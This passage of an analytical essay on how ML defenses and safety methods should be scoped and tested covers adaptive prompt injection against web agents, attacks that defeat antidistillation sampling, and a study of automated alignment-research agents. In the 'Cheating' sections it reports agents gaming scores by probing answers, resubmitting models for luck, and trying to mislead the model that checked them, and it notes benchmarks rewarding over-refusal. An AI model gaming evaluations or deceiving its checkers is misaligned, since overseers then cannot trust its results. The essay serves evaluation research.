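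If only the first round counts, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues posted on the conference website gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

The extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In three of the scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who couldn't see them won none of 36, although both groups had 15 tries.

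When Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word, the attacks worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials but on a different model in only 11.8%. A list of prompts that broke earlier models may therefore be a weak test of a new model, even before anyone adds a defense.

In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) published *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which presents a benchmark for agents that browse the web. Their attacker controls a pop-up and the page it leads to, knows how the defense works but not its weights, and gets ten rounds per page. They exclude changes to individual pixels and attacks that involve a compromised user or browser. They warn that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

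Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defenses had already failed against the benchmark's fixed pages. Four defenses that had stopped every attack from an older benchmark show the difference. These are the attack success rates for an agent that reads both the screen and a list of the page's buttons and links:

| Defense | Older fixed pages | New fixed pages | New pages adapted to the defense |
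|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-0.8B | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The older pop-ups display the malicious request openly, while the new ones look like ordinary notices and hide the harmful link. This change caused nearly all of the drop in both WARD detectors' performance, and adapting the pages reduced it only slightly further.

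SnapGuard did well on the new fixed pages largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain borders happened to trigger. Its apparent protection mostly disappeared once the attacker could adapt the pages.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Attack success on the fixed pages fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%.

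## Antidistillation sampling, one defense with both kinds of failure

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark limits the attacker to ten rounds per page, so readers know what its scores cover. Designers of defenses against distillation rarely state such a limit. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Many developers distill their own models, but a competitor can also buy access to a commercial model and collect its answers. The most useful outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer.

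*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed altering a teacher model's traces so that they still reach the right answer but make poor training data. Other researchers have since weakened the defense with several attacks. Some stayed within the limits that the original test set for the attacker, while others needed more queries or a different interface.

### How the defense spoils training data

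A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It gives every possible next token x a probability p(x) and draws one at random. Antidistillation sampling gives each token the score

log p(x) / τ + λ × Δ(x)

and draws x with a probability proportional to e raised to that score. The temperature τ controls how random the output is. Δ(x) estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on x, and λ sets how much weight that estimate gets. At λ = 0, the teacher samples normally.

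The defender doesn't know which student model a competitor will train, so it uses a small proxy model instead. The defender makes two copies of the proxy, shifts the weights of one slightly in the direction that raises its error on a set of math problems, and shifts the other the opposite way. Δ(x) is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two copies give token x, divided by the size of the shift between them. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the other copy does, training on that token pushes a student toward the worse copy. The defender prepares both copies in advance, so each new token needs only two extra runs of the proxy.

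In an invented example with τ = 1, the teacher gives token A a 60% chance and token B 40%, and λ × Δ is 0.5 higher for B. B's chance rises to 52%, so B overtakes A. If the teacher had given A 99%, B would only have risen from 1% to 1.6%. The defense therefore has the most effect where the teacher is unsure what to write next.

Savani and colleagues tested the method mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion. When λ was high enough to lower the teacher's accuracy to 70%, the student was less accurate after distillation than before. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when it lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%. A much weaker setting of the method lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break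 a Distillation Defense?*, summarize the tradeoff as about a 40% loss of student accuracy for a 20% drop in teacher accuracy.

Savani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, but they describe it broadly. They aim to alter tokens so that training on them "cannot" improve a student on the chosen task, and they conclude that the method is effective in blocking distillation. They don't say how many queries the attacker may make or what the attacker may do with the traces.

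### A threat model with three parts

Libon and colleagues propose that every such defense should state its threat model as a triple (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher. The data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. The interface profile P describes what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the response, and what the attacker receives.

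Researchers usually treat Q and D as one number because they send each prompt once. But a good new prompt can take a lot of work to write, while repeating an old one takes only another call. The attacker can ask again when an answer is wrong if Q is larger than D, but has to choose which prompts to use if Q is smaller.

The interface also varies between providers. Some let the user write the first words of the model's response, which is called prefilling. DeepSeek offers this, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider may replace reasoning traces with summaries or return the probability of each token along with the text.

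This framework doesn't limit what the attacker does after receiving the responses, including filtering them, rewriting them and training the student. The provider can limit calls to its own model but cannot control the attacker's computers.

### Deleting the repetitions

Libon and colleagues kept the original models, training setup and data, and fixed D at 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They tested five values of λ between 0.0553 and 0.107, a range in which the teacher stays at least 70% accurate.

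For the first test, they also kept Q equal to D and allowed only plain prompts and text responses, as in the original evaluation. They noticed that altered traces often get stuck in repetition. Once a strange token has appeared a few times, the teacher becomes more likely to write it again, and sometimes repeats it until the trace reaches the length limit. In one trace, the teacher solved a problem about a dog correctly and then printed "xD" on line after line.

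A short program removed most of this. In three passes over each trace, it reduced any run of five or more identical characters to one, deleted identical neighboring lines, and collapsed repeated sequences of up to six tokens. It used no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. The student recovered much of its lost accuracy, and at all five strengths it did better than before distillation.

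This is a partial in-scope failure. The cleaned traces were worse training data than ordinary ones, so the defense still reduced what the student learned. But a teacher with 70% accuracy could produce traces that were worse than useless to a student only if the attacker didn't clean them.

Libon and colleagues tried other ways of cleaning the traces. The most effective removed repetitions and also deleted nonsensical tokens picked out by GPT-4o mini. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped very little, and deleting tokens to which the student model assigned low probability made things worse.

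Kolter, one of the defense's designers, had expected this kind of attack. In a 2025 talk, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, he said that the method was not yet practical and that he was sure people could get around it with filters or further sampling "after the fact" (Kolter, 2025). He said this more than a year before Libon and colleagues published their attack, but the paper doesn't contain the warning. Excluding filters from the threat model would also fail one of the conditions from the Sabre dispute, because it rules out a method without describing an attacker who couldn't use it, and anyone able to train a 3-billion-parameter student can delete repeated lines.

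In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar weakness. Their attacker makes no new queries and leaves the traces unchanged, but gives some more weight in training. At each step, it estimates how much each trace would improve the student on a separate set of problems, then multiplies that trace's influence by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate. Traces full of repeated words get little weight.

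| | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the defense | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Teacher with the defense | 82.1% | 61.2% |
| Student trained on undefended traces | 57% | 15.2% |
| Student trained on defended traces, equal weights | 34% | 9.0% |
| Student trained on defended traces, adjusted weights | 51.5% | 13.5% |

On GSM8K, the defense appeared to lower the student's score by 23 points, but with this attacker the student lost only about 5, the same as the teacher. The defense kept some advantage on MATH, where the teacher lost less than a point and the student nearly 2, though these results varied more between runs. Allouah and colleagues regard the leakage they measured as a minimum, since a more capable attacker could also choose prompts or rewrite the traces.

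### Doubling the queries

Libon and colleagues next raised Q from D to as much as 4D, or 20,924 calls, while keeping the same 5,231 prompts. The attacker asked again, up to twice, whenever the teacher answered incorrectly, and removed repetitions from everything collected. Asking again had made little difference when Q equaled D, because each repeat used a call that could have gone to a new prompt.

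The student's accuracy rose steadily as the budget grew. At the three smallest values of λ, a student given 2D calls nearly matched one trained on normally sampled traces. Libon and colleagues describe the contrast as a 40% loss under one threat model and only a few percent under another.

Savani and colleagues never specified Q in their original claim, so it is unclear whether this failure is in scope. They collected one response per prompt, so Q equaled D in their experiment, but they didn't present this as a limit on the attacker. If their claim covers only the attacker they tested, the doubled budget is outside it. But the word "cannot" suggests that the claim covers anyone who trains on the teacher's outputs, and in that case the result helps to refute it.

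Designers can defend the narrow reading by pointing to an established convention. According to Libon and colleagues, earlier tests of such defenses also sent each prompt once, as did experiments in the wider literature on copying models through their APIs. But this is a convention for running experiments, and nobody seems to have argued that attackers couldn't send a prompt twice. The number 5,231 came from taking 70% of a benchmark's training problems.

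The result is therefore better described as exposing an unstated assumption than a scope limit. It would have been a scope limit if the paper had said that it covered only attackers restricted to one call per prompt. Readers could then have judged whether that restriction was realistic. One reason to doubt it is OpenAI's allegation, cited by Libon and colleagues, that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers to avoid detection.

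### Prefilling one token

For the third test, Libon and colleagues changed only the interface, letting the attacker prefill each response with the single token "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. At the larger budgets, its accuracy almost fully recovered at all five values of λ.

The prefilled token helps because it makes the teacher more certain about what comes next. As in the invented example, a fixed push toward harmful tokens changes the top choice less often when the teacher strongly prefers one token. The measurements fit this explanation. The defense replaced the teacher's preferred token more often at positions where the teacher was uncertain, and the prefill made such positions rarer throughout the trace.

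Libon and colleagues overstate what a one-token prefix does by itself when they write that it can neutralize the defense. The near-complete recovery also required extra queries and removing repetitions.

The case for treating prefilling as outside the defense's scope is stronger than the case for excluding extra queries. The original experiments used an ordinary prompt, and Kolter's talk described a third party who gets only samples from the teacher. The provider can also prevent prefilling by disabling the feature. But the paper doesn't say that the defense needs an API without prefilling, and a company that offers prefilling would need to know that before relying on the published results.

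### Giving the attacker a user's budget

If Q = D is arbitrary, so is Q = 2D. An attacker could always ask for a larger budget and a designer for a smaller one. Libon and colleagues suggest calculating it from the cost that the defense imposes on ordinary users. A weaker teacher gives more wrong answers, so a user who needs a right one has to ask more often. The matched-utility budget gives the attacker the same allowance:

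Q = D × the average number of calls a legitimate user needs to get a correct answer.

In an invented example, a defended teacher solves half the prompts with probability 0.95 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.45, for an average accuracy of 70%. A user needs about 1.05 calls on average for an easy prompt and 2.22 for a hard one, or 1.64 overall. With 5,231 prompts, the attacker gets about 8,600 calls. Dividing D by the average accuracy would give only about 7,500, because it understates how many attempts the hard prompts take.

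The budget grows with λ, so a designer can't strengthen the defense without giving the attacker more queries. At the higher strengths in the 70% range, an attacker with this budget recovered nearly all of the student's lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues estimated this recovery by interpolating between the budgets they had tested. They averaged the number of calls only over prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts (over 90% of them), so the true budgets are somewhat larger.

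One weakness of the rule is that it assumes people can tell when an answer is wrong, as they can on a benchmark with an answer key. A user with an open question may accept a wrong answer and never ask again. Another weakness is that the rule counts only wrong answers as harm to the user. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can switch to another language in the middle of an English problem, which makes a trace less useful even if the final answer is right.

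The matched-utility budget also sets only the ratio of Q to D, not the number of prompts an attacker is likely to have. A rival company may be willing to pay for far more calls per prompt than an ordinary user would make. The budget works better as a minimum that every designer should test than as an estimate of what a determined attacker would spend.

### Choosing a threat model in advance

Libon and colleagues offer three principles for making the choice. Budgets should be realistic for an attacker, judged against the attacker's next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. The interface should match the API on which the provider will deploy the defense, and the provider should retest whenever that API changes. A paper that proposes a defense should report results for several threat models, because a single score doesn't show how quickly the protection disappears as Q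 grows.

Their evidence comes from one defense, one set of math problems and one main combination of teacher and student. They never varied D, and they didn't test an attacker with fewer calls than prompts or an API that returns token probabilities or summarizes the traces. They weren't looking for the strongest attack, so the remaining protection could be smaller than they measured.

The triple also doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the defense, which is part of an ordinary threat model. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) shows why this matters. It criticizes earlier studies for assuming naive distillation. Its own defense changes the style of the traces, and it tests that defense against attackers who paraphrase them. Paraphrasing with an older program failed to restore the student's accuracy. But in the test with a modern language model, the rewriting instructions were generic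 because the paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know which styles the defense uses. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the test should assume that the attacker knows how the styles work.

The triple also leaves open when to measure the student. Libon and colleagues measured it immediately after distillation, as everyone else had. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, continued training the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its correct answers. They used antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Afterwards, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one distilled from undefended traces. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the defended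 traces were still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless.

Those experiments used very small models, with a student of half a billion parameters, so the effect may differ at the scale of a commercial attack. But the extra training needs no more queries, prompts or access to the teacher. The framework of Libon and colleagues does not count it against the attacker, so every threat model they tested allows it, including the one with Q = D.

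## Automated alignment researchers and the tests withheld from them

Antidistillation sampling was designed with no limit on the attacker's queries, so Libon and colleagues had to propose limits afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) chose the tests themselves instead of leaving that choice to the methods' designers, which were AI agents. The agents designed training methods without seeing some of the tests. They worked on ten alignment failures, which are kinds of unwanted behavior such as lying, flattering the user or complying with jailbreaks.

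An earlier experiment showed why such agents need hidden tests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents scored 0.97 on comparing chat responses, while two researchers who spent a week tuning existing methods scored 0.23. But the agents' best method scored 0.94 on math and only 0.47 on code, as The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Another leading method produced no measurable gain on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.

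The agents also cheated. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. They also found shortcuts in the data, such as choosing the most common answer to a math problem because it is often right. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the math and coding problems set aside by Wen and colleagues, who therefore advised others to test such methods on entirely new datasets.

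### How the agents worked

In the August study, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Another model checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and any training text from the agent or a larger model. The agent then spent about 30 minutes training a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on each other's code.

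For each failure, the agents knew the names of three to five development benchmarks and the model's starting score on each, but never saw the test questions. They also knew that there was one more, hidden benchmark, but its data was stored in a user account they couldn't read.

### Headroom closed and the geometric mean

Chen and colleagues measured progress on a benchmark b as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

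closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of this headroom. If the score falls, the value is negative.

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these values, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Suppose a method closes 90% of the headroom on one of three benchmarks and 2% on each of the others. Its ordinary average is 31%, but its geometric mean is 7%. A method that closes 30% on each benchmark gets 30% by either measure. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the score is zero.

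The penalty affected the results of the sycophancy experiments, which aimed to stop a model giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. In one run, Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary supervised training. The best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark but 1.1% on another, and the run's overall score never exceeded 4.5%.

### Same mechanism, different distribution

The hidden benchmark had to test the same cause of the bad behavior as the development benchmarks, using either new scenarios or material from a different domain.

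Deception illustrates the first criterion. A small model may lie under pressure, as when it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but gives another answer after the user offers $200 to hear something else. A model may also lie because somebody instructs it to. Chen and colleagues treat these as two mechanisms because a fix for one may not work on the other. Failing to stop instructed lies would not count against a method built to stop lies told under pressure.

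The mechanism works much like a threat model because it determines which failures refute the claim. The second criterion requires testing the method on new material to guard against overfitting to the evaluation.

A threat model for images comes with a distance that anyone can measure, but nobody has an equivalent measure for mechanisms. The benchmarks also report average behavior on a fixed set of questions, not robust accuracy. A good score means that a model lies less often under the kind of pressure tested, but a determined user might still find another kind that works.

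The table lists each hidden test by how far Chen and colleagues place it from the development set. The second column gives the winning method's geometric mean on the development benchmarks. They later tried a method for the same failure on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Failure | Headroom closed in development | Hidden test | What is new | Larger model |
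|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 41% | Other text-adventure games from a development benchmark | Scenarios | 4.7× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | European privacy-law cases from a development benchmark | Scenarios | 3.7× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions, with repeated pushback | Domain | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks and another grader | Domain | 1.8× |
| Deception | 82% | Other incentives to lie | Domain | 4.5× |
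| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | Domain | 2.7× |
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set points against ethics | Domain | 2× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Domain | 2× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | Domain and format | 2× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations | Domain and format | 2× |

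The tests for power seeking and privacy are near holdouts, hidden tests that closely resemble the development tests. The shortcuts in the earlier experiment survived tests of roughly this kind, so these two results are the weakest evidence against overfitting. The labels are also approximate. For example, the sycophancy test counts as a new domain, but its repeated pushback arguably changes the format too.

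### Results on the hidden tests and audits

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no real effect on that benchmark and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would rise about one time in a thousand. The count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

Chen and colleagues also applied methods to larger models by repeating the training, and the gains persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, such as Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama. Those methods are therefore less likely to exploit the quirks of one model, though the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

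The third check was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario and talked to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. Another rated the model's worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

Chen and colleagues give exact Petri ratings for two failures at three turns. The prompt-injection method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the best possible rating of 1. The deception method lowered it from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the headroom on the development benchmarks. Petri ratings and benchmark scores are not directly comparable, but the two methods differ widely. The deception method may fit its development tests too closely. It trains the model on direct questions,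 passages to continue and false premises, and the three development benchmarks cover similar material, namely known facts, continuations and disinformation.

A higher development score also didn't reliably mean a safer model. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard got a Petri rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method got 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues point out that small models may have a limit to how safe they can become, and that four methods per failure are too few to tell.

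In an experiment on sycophancy, the agents closed 34% of the headroom when they could train only with methods that a judge considered surprising, compared with 23% without this restriction. But in the Petri audits, the winner under this restriction did worse than the earlier winner and was barely better than the untrained model.

Ordinary abilities also declined. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. A method failed the capability check only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it ruled out a collapse but not a substantial loss.

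### Optimizing a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether several development benchmarks were necessary by having one team optimize for only one, a prompt-injection benchmark called Open-Prompt-Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on the other two development benchmarks, which use attacks from an online game called Tensor Trust. The ordinary average of the three figures is about 20%, but the geometric mean rule would have given the method zero.

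This result contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test questions. An agent that sees only scores can still overfit by keeping the changes that raise them.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the hidden test. A chart in the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on the hidden prompt-injection benchmark, a result the accompanying text doesn't mention. That benchmark differs from the development set in both domain and format, so it should have been one of the hardest to pass by overfitting. Yet a method that failed on two of the three development benchmarks would have passed it.

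A likely explanation is that the hidden benchmark and Open-Prompt-Injection both plant an instruction in material the model is processing, while one of the Tensor Trust benchmarks tests whether attackers can make a model reveal a secret. So how different a test looks is a poor guide to which faults it can detect. Chen and colleagues had already grouped the benchmarks under one mechanism, so by their rule the −11.9% is an in-scope failure, although someone defending the agent could argue that revealing a secret is a separate mechanism and that the result is therefore a scope limit.

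The jailbreak version of the experiment used three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the headroom, depending on the benchmark. But when each team's winner was tested on three benchmarks it hadn't optimized, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On StrongREJECT, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed a check for over-refusal. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

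### Selecting methods with the hidden test

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose methods. Before the Petri audits and the trials on larger models, they took the top three methods for each failure and kept the one with the best hidden score. They acknowledge that choosing between candidates this way makes the benchmark a validation set. The result on all ten hidden benchmarks isn't affected by this selection because it uses the top method on each leaderboard, whatever its hidden score.

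Choosing the best of three methods inflates its score much less than choosing the best of 150, roughly the number that agents tried per failure. Suppose every method has a true accuracy of 70% and the benchmark has 200 questions, about the average in this study. If luck were independent for each method, the best of three would score about 73% and the best of 150 nearly 79%. Methods tested on the same questions share some of their luck, so the real effects are smaller.

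The larger-model trials reuse the benchmark from method selection, so only the model is new. Petri is the cleaner test because Chen and colleagues didn't use it to select anything. It therefore has the role that Athalye and colleagues gave to a final adaptive attack, though it isn't fully adaptive. The auditor gets the name of the mechanism and instructions to create a new scenario, but no description of the training method and no instructions to look for that method's weaknesses.

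In the study's most ambitious experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri ratings as its target. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is a development score, so it isn't comparable to the Petri results for the smaller models, where Petri was a withheld test.

### Cheating

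A monitoring system read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that checked its proposal. Some cases fell into more than one group.

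Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result, so known cheating doesn't explain the main findings. But the 2.4% includes only detected attempts, and detection relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

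The other 97.6% of methods could still overfit without breaking a rule. Monitoring for misconduct can't replace a test that the agents haven't optimized.

### A scope set by the evaluators

Sabre's designers tried to exclude certain attacks after their defense failed. The agents in this study couldn't do that, because Chen and colleagues decided what counted as the same mechanism and kept the hidden data from the agents during the runs. But they published that decision together with the results, so outsiders have to rely on their account of which came first.

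The judgment about mechanisms is the weak point. Chen and colleagues separate two mechanisms partly because a fix for one may not transfer to the other. If researchers applied that reasoning after seeing the results, they could excuse every failure to transfer, just as they could excuse every successful attack by redrawing the threat model. Choosing the benchmarks first prevents this, but the grouping could still be wrong.

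The first version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate, since people had to choose them. The title, which originally described mitigating alignment failures "reliably", now limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The study does not cover research whose results are hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that human reviewers are likely to miss agents' mistakes in such research.

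Even a correctly drawn scope may be too narrow for the people who use the result. A company that deploys a model wants it to be honest, whether the reason to lie is a bribe, an instruction or something no benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues define their deception category as stating a known falsehood under pressure, but call it just "deception" in the charts and summaries. The Petri audits don't widen the evidence, because they target the same mechanism. Someone who reads that a method closed 82% of the deception gap could easily assume it also reduces lying on instruction, which the study never tested.

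### What the agents' papers leave out

The agents had a good opportunity to state limits of their own. Each wrote its paper before training, and the system froze the text so that the agent couldn't revise its explanation after seeing the score. The agents had to describe their motivation, related work, training method, data and setup, and declare that they had followed the rules, but they didn't have to say where the method should fail.

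The predictions in the example papers are mostly optimistic. One sycophancy paper predicts that its training will carry over to unseen questions in which a user applies pressure, but it doesn't name any kind of pressure under which the method is expected to fail. The winning deception paper states that its false premises come from short lists of capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents. A reader might suspect that the method would work less well on lies about a model's own actions, but the paper neither predicts this nor rules it out.

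In the study's literature survey, each entry on a published method had to explain when the idea would help and when it wouldn't. The agents regularly read these explanations but never had to write one about their own work.

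## How to tell a scope limit from overfitting, and where the cases differ

The agents in the 2026 study never had to say where their methods should fail, so a later failure would be hard to classify as a scope limit or overfitting. The designers in the other five cases made their own claims, though some were much clearer than others.

| Case | Claim | When stated | New attack or test | Inside the claim? | Verdict |
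|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2017) | Resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST | Before the attack | Large changes to a few pixels | No | Scope limit |
| Defenses of 2018 and 2020 | White-box robustness within a fixed budget | Before the attack | Adaptive attacks within the same budget | Yes | In-scope failure for 7 of 9 in 2018 and all 13 in 2020 |
| Sabre (2024) | White-box robustness within a fixed budget | Before the attack, with exclusions added afterwards | The designers' own attack with one line corrected | Yes | In-scope failure |
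| Language-model defenses (2025) | Few jailbreaks or prompt injections succeed | Before the attack, but often incompletely | Adaptive searches for new prompts | Yes for StruQ, unclear for Spotlighting | In-scope failure of StruQ's broad claim, no verdict on Spotlighting |
| Antidistillation sampling (2025) | Training on the outputs "cannot" improve a student | Before the attack, with no limits on the attacker | Deleting repetitions; extra queries; prefilling | Yes for deletion, otherwise unclear | Partial in-scope failure, plus unstated assumptions |
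| Automated alignment research (2026) | Methods reduce a failure on new tests of the same mechanism | Chosen before the runs, published with the results | One hidden benchmark for each failure | Yes, in the researchers' judgment | Passed all ten, overfitting still possible |

Adversarial training and k-Winners-Take-All both fell to 0% accuracy under a new attack, but only the second result refuted a claim.

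### Four questions

Four questions are enough to classify most failures:

1. Did the designers state a claim before the failure?
2. Does the claim cover the failing case?
3. Does the method pass fresh tests inside the claim?
4. Is the claim wide enough to matter?

A test is fresh if nobody used it or its scores to develop the method, and if it differs from the development tests in whatever the method might have adapted to. New photographs altered by the same attack may not qualify, because a network can learn to resist that attack on any photograph.

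| Claim stated first? | Covers the case? | Passes fresh tests inside it? | Wide enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | No verdict possible |
| Yes | Unclear | Any answer | Any answer | No verdict on this case; the claim has an unstated assumption |
| Yes | Yes | No, it fails others too | Any answer | In-scope failure; the good scores don't carry over |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from this one | Any answer | In-scope failure; a narrower claim might survive |
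| Yes | No | No | Any answer | The claim is false, but this case doesn't show it |
| Yes | No | Nobody has tried | Any answer | Outside the claim, which remains untested |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Scope limit |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | True but of little use |

"True" in the last row means only that the claim has survived so far.

The answer to the fourth question depends on who wants to use the method. A true claim can be useful only to some people, such as those studying how networks learn.

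"No verdict possible" is a criticism of the designers, since they could have prevented it. It doesn't mean that the method works.

### When the claim is silent

Many disputes get stuck on the second question because the claim doesn't mention the disputed point. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, offer a way to find such gaps. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker along four dimensions:

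| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Features | Which parts of the input the attacker can read |
| Algorithms | What the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and the trained model |
| Instances | Which training examples the attacker has |
| Leverage | Which parts of the input the attacker can change |

For each dimension, they ask whether a paper specifies the attacker's limits, and answer "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant". Of the nine attack papers they checked, five omitted at least one relevant dimension, and all five omitted leverage. The paper that introduced FGSM omitted three. For example, its attack requires someone who can read and change every pixel, but the paper doesn't specify this.

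An omission like this can change the result completely. Suciu and colleagues ran an existing attack on a classifier of handwritten digits and varied how much of the picture the attacker could change. The attack succeeded 80% of the time both with no restriction and when the attacker could change 62% of the picture. The success rate fell to 34% when the attacker could change 41% of the picture, and to 4% when the attacker could change 18%. A defense paper that reported the 4% without mentioning the restriction would mislead its readers.

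Suciu and colleagues ask whether a defense works by hiding information or by limiting what the attacker can do. The question about limits is just as useful for examining what a defense claims. Applying their leverage dimension to antidistillation sampling, for example, would show that the paper doesn't mention prefilling.

Checking the claim against the framework's dimensions would not reveal the missing query limit, because the framework treats the number of queries as a separate constraint. The triple that Libon and colleagues propose includes queries but leaves out what the attacker knows about the defense, which the framework's algorithms dimension covers. Designers who want to find the gaps in a claim should therefore check it against both lists.

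If a method's stated scope doesn't make clear whether it covers a failure that has already happened, a convention that existed before the failure can sometimes settle the question. If there is no such convention, an evaluator can report the conclusion under each reading of the scope, but neither the method's proponents nor its critics should get to choose the reading that suits them.

### Why failure on a far case settles nothing

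When a method passes its development tests and then fails on a very different case, it may be sound within a narrow range that excludes the new case, or it may work on little besides those tests. Both explanations predict the failure, so the failure alone gives almost no reason to prefer either.

An invented example shows how little a far failure adds. A reader starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. A sound but narrow method fails the far test 90% of the time, and an overfitted one 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability of overfitting is

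0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

The reader has learned almost nothing from the first test. Now suppose the method is also given a new test within its claimed scope, which a sound method fails 5% of the time and an overfitted one 80% of the time. If the two tests are otherwise independent, failing the second raises the probability of overfitting to 94%, and passing it lowers the probability to 18%.

A failure far outside a method's stated scope doesn't show whether the method is overfitted or just limited in scope, so neither a critic nor the designer can cite it as proof. The designer can correctly say that the failure doesn't refute the claim that the method works within its scope, but that doesn't show that the claim is true. A designer who has only scores from the cases used to develop the method has little evidence for it.

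Passing a far test is somewhat more informative, because an overfitted method will usually fail it. But an overfitted method can still pass by luck or because the far test resembles a development test.

### How common narrow tests are

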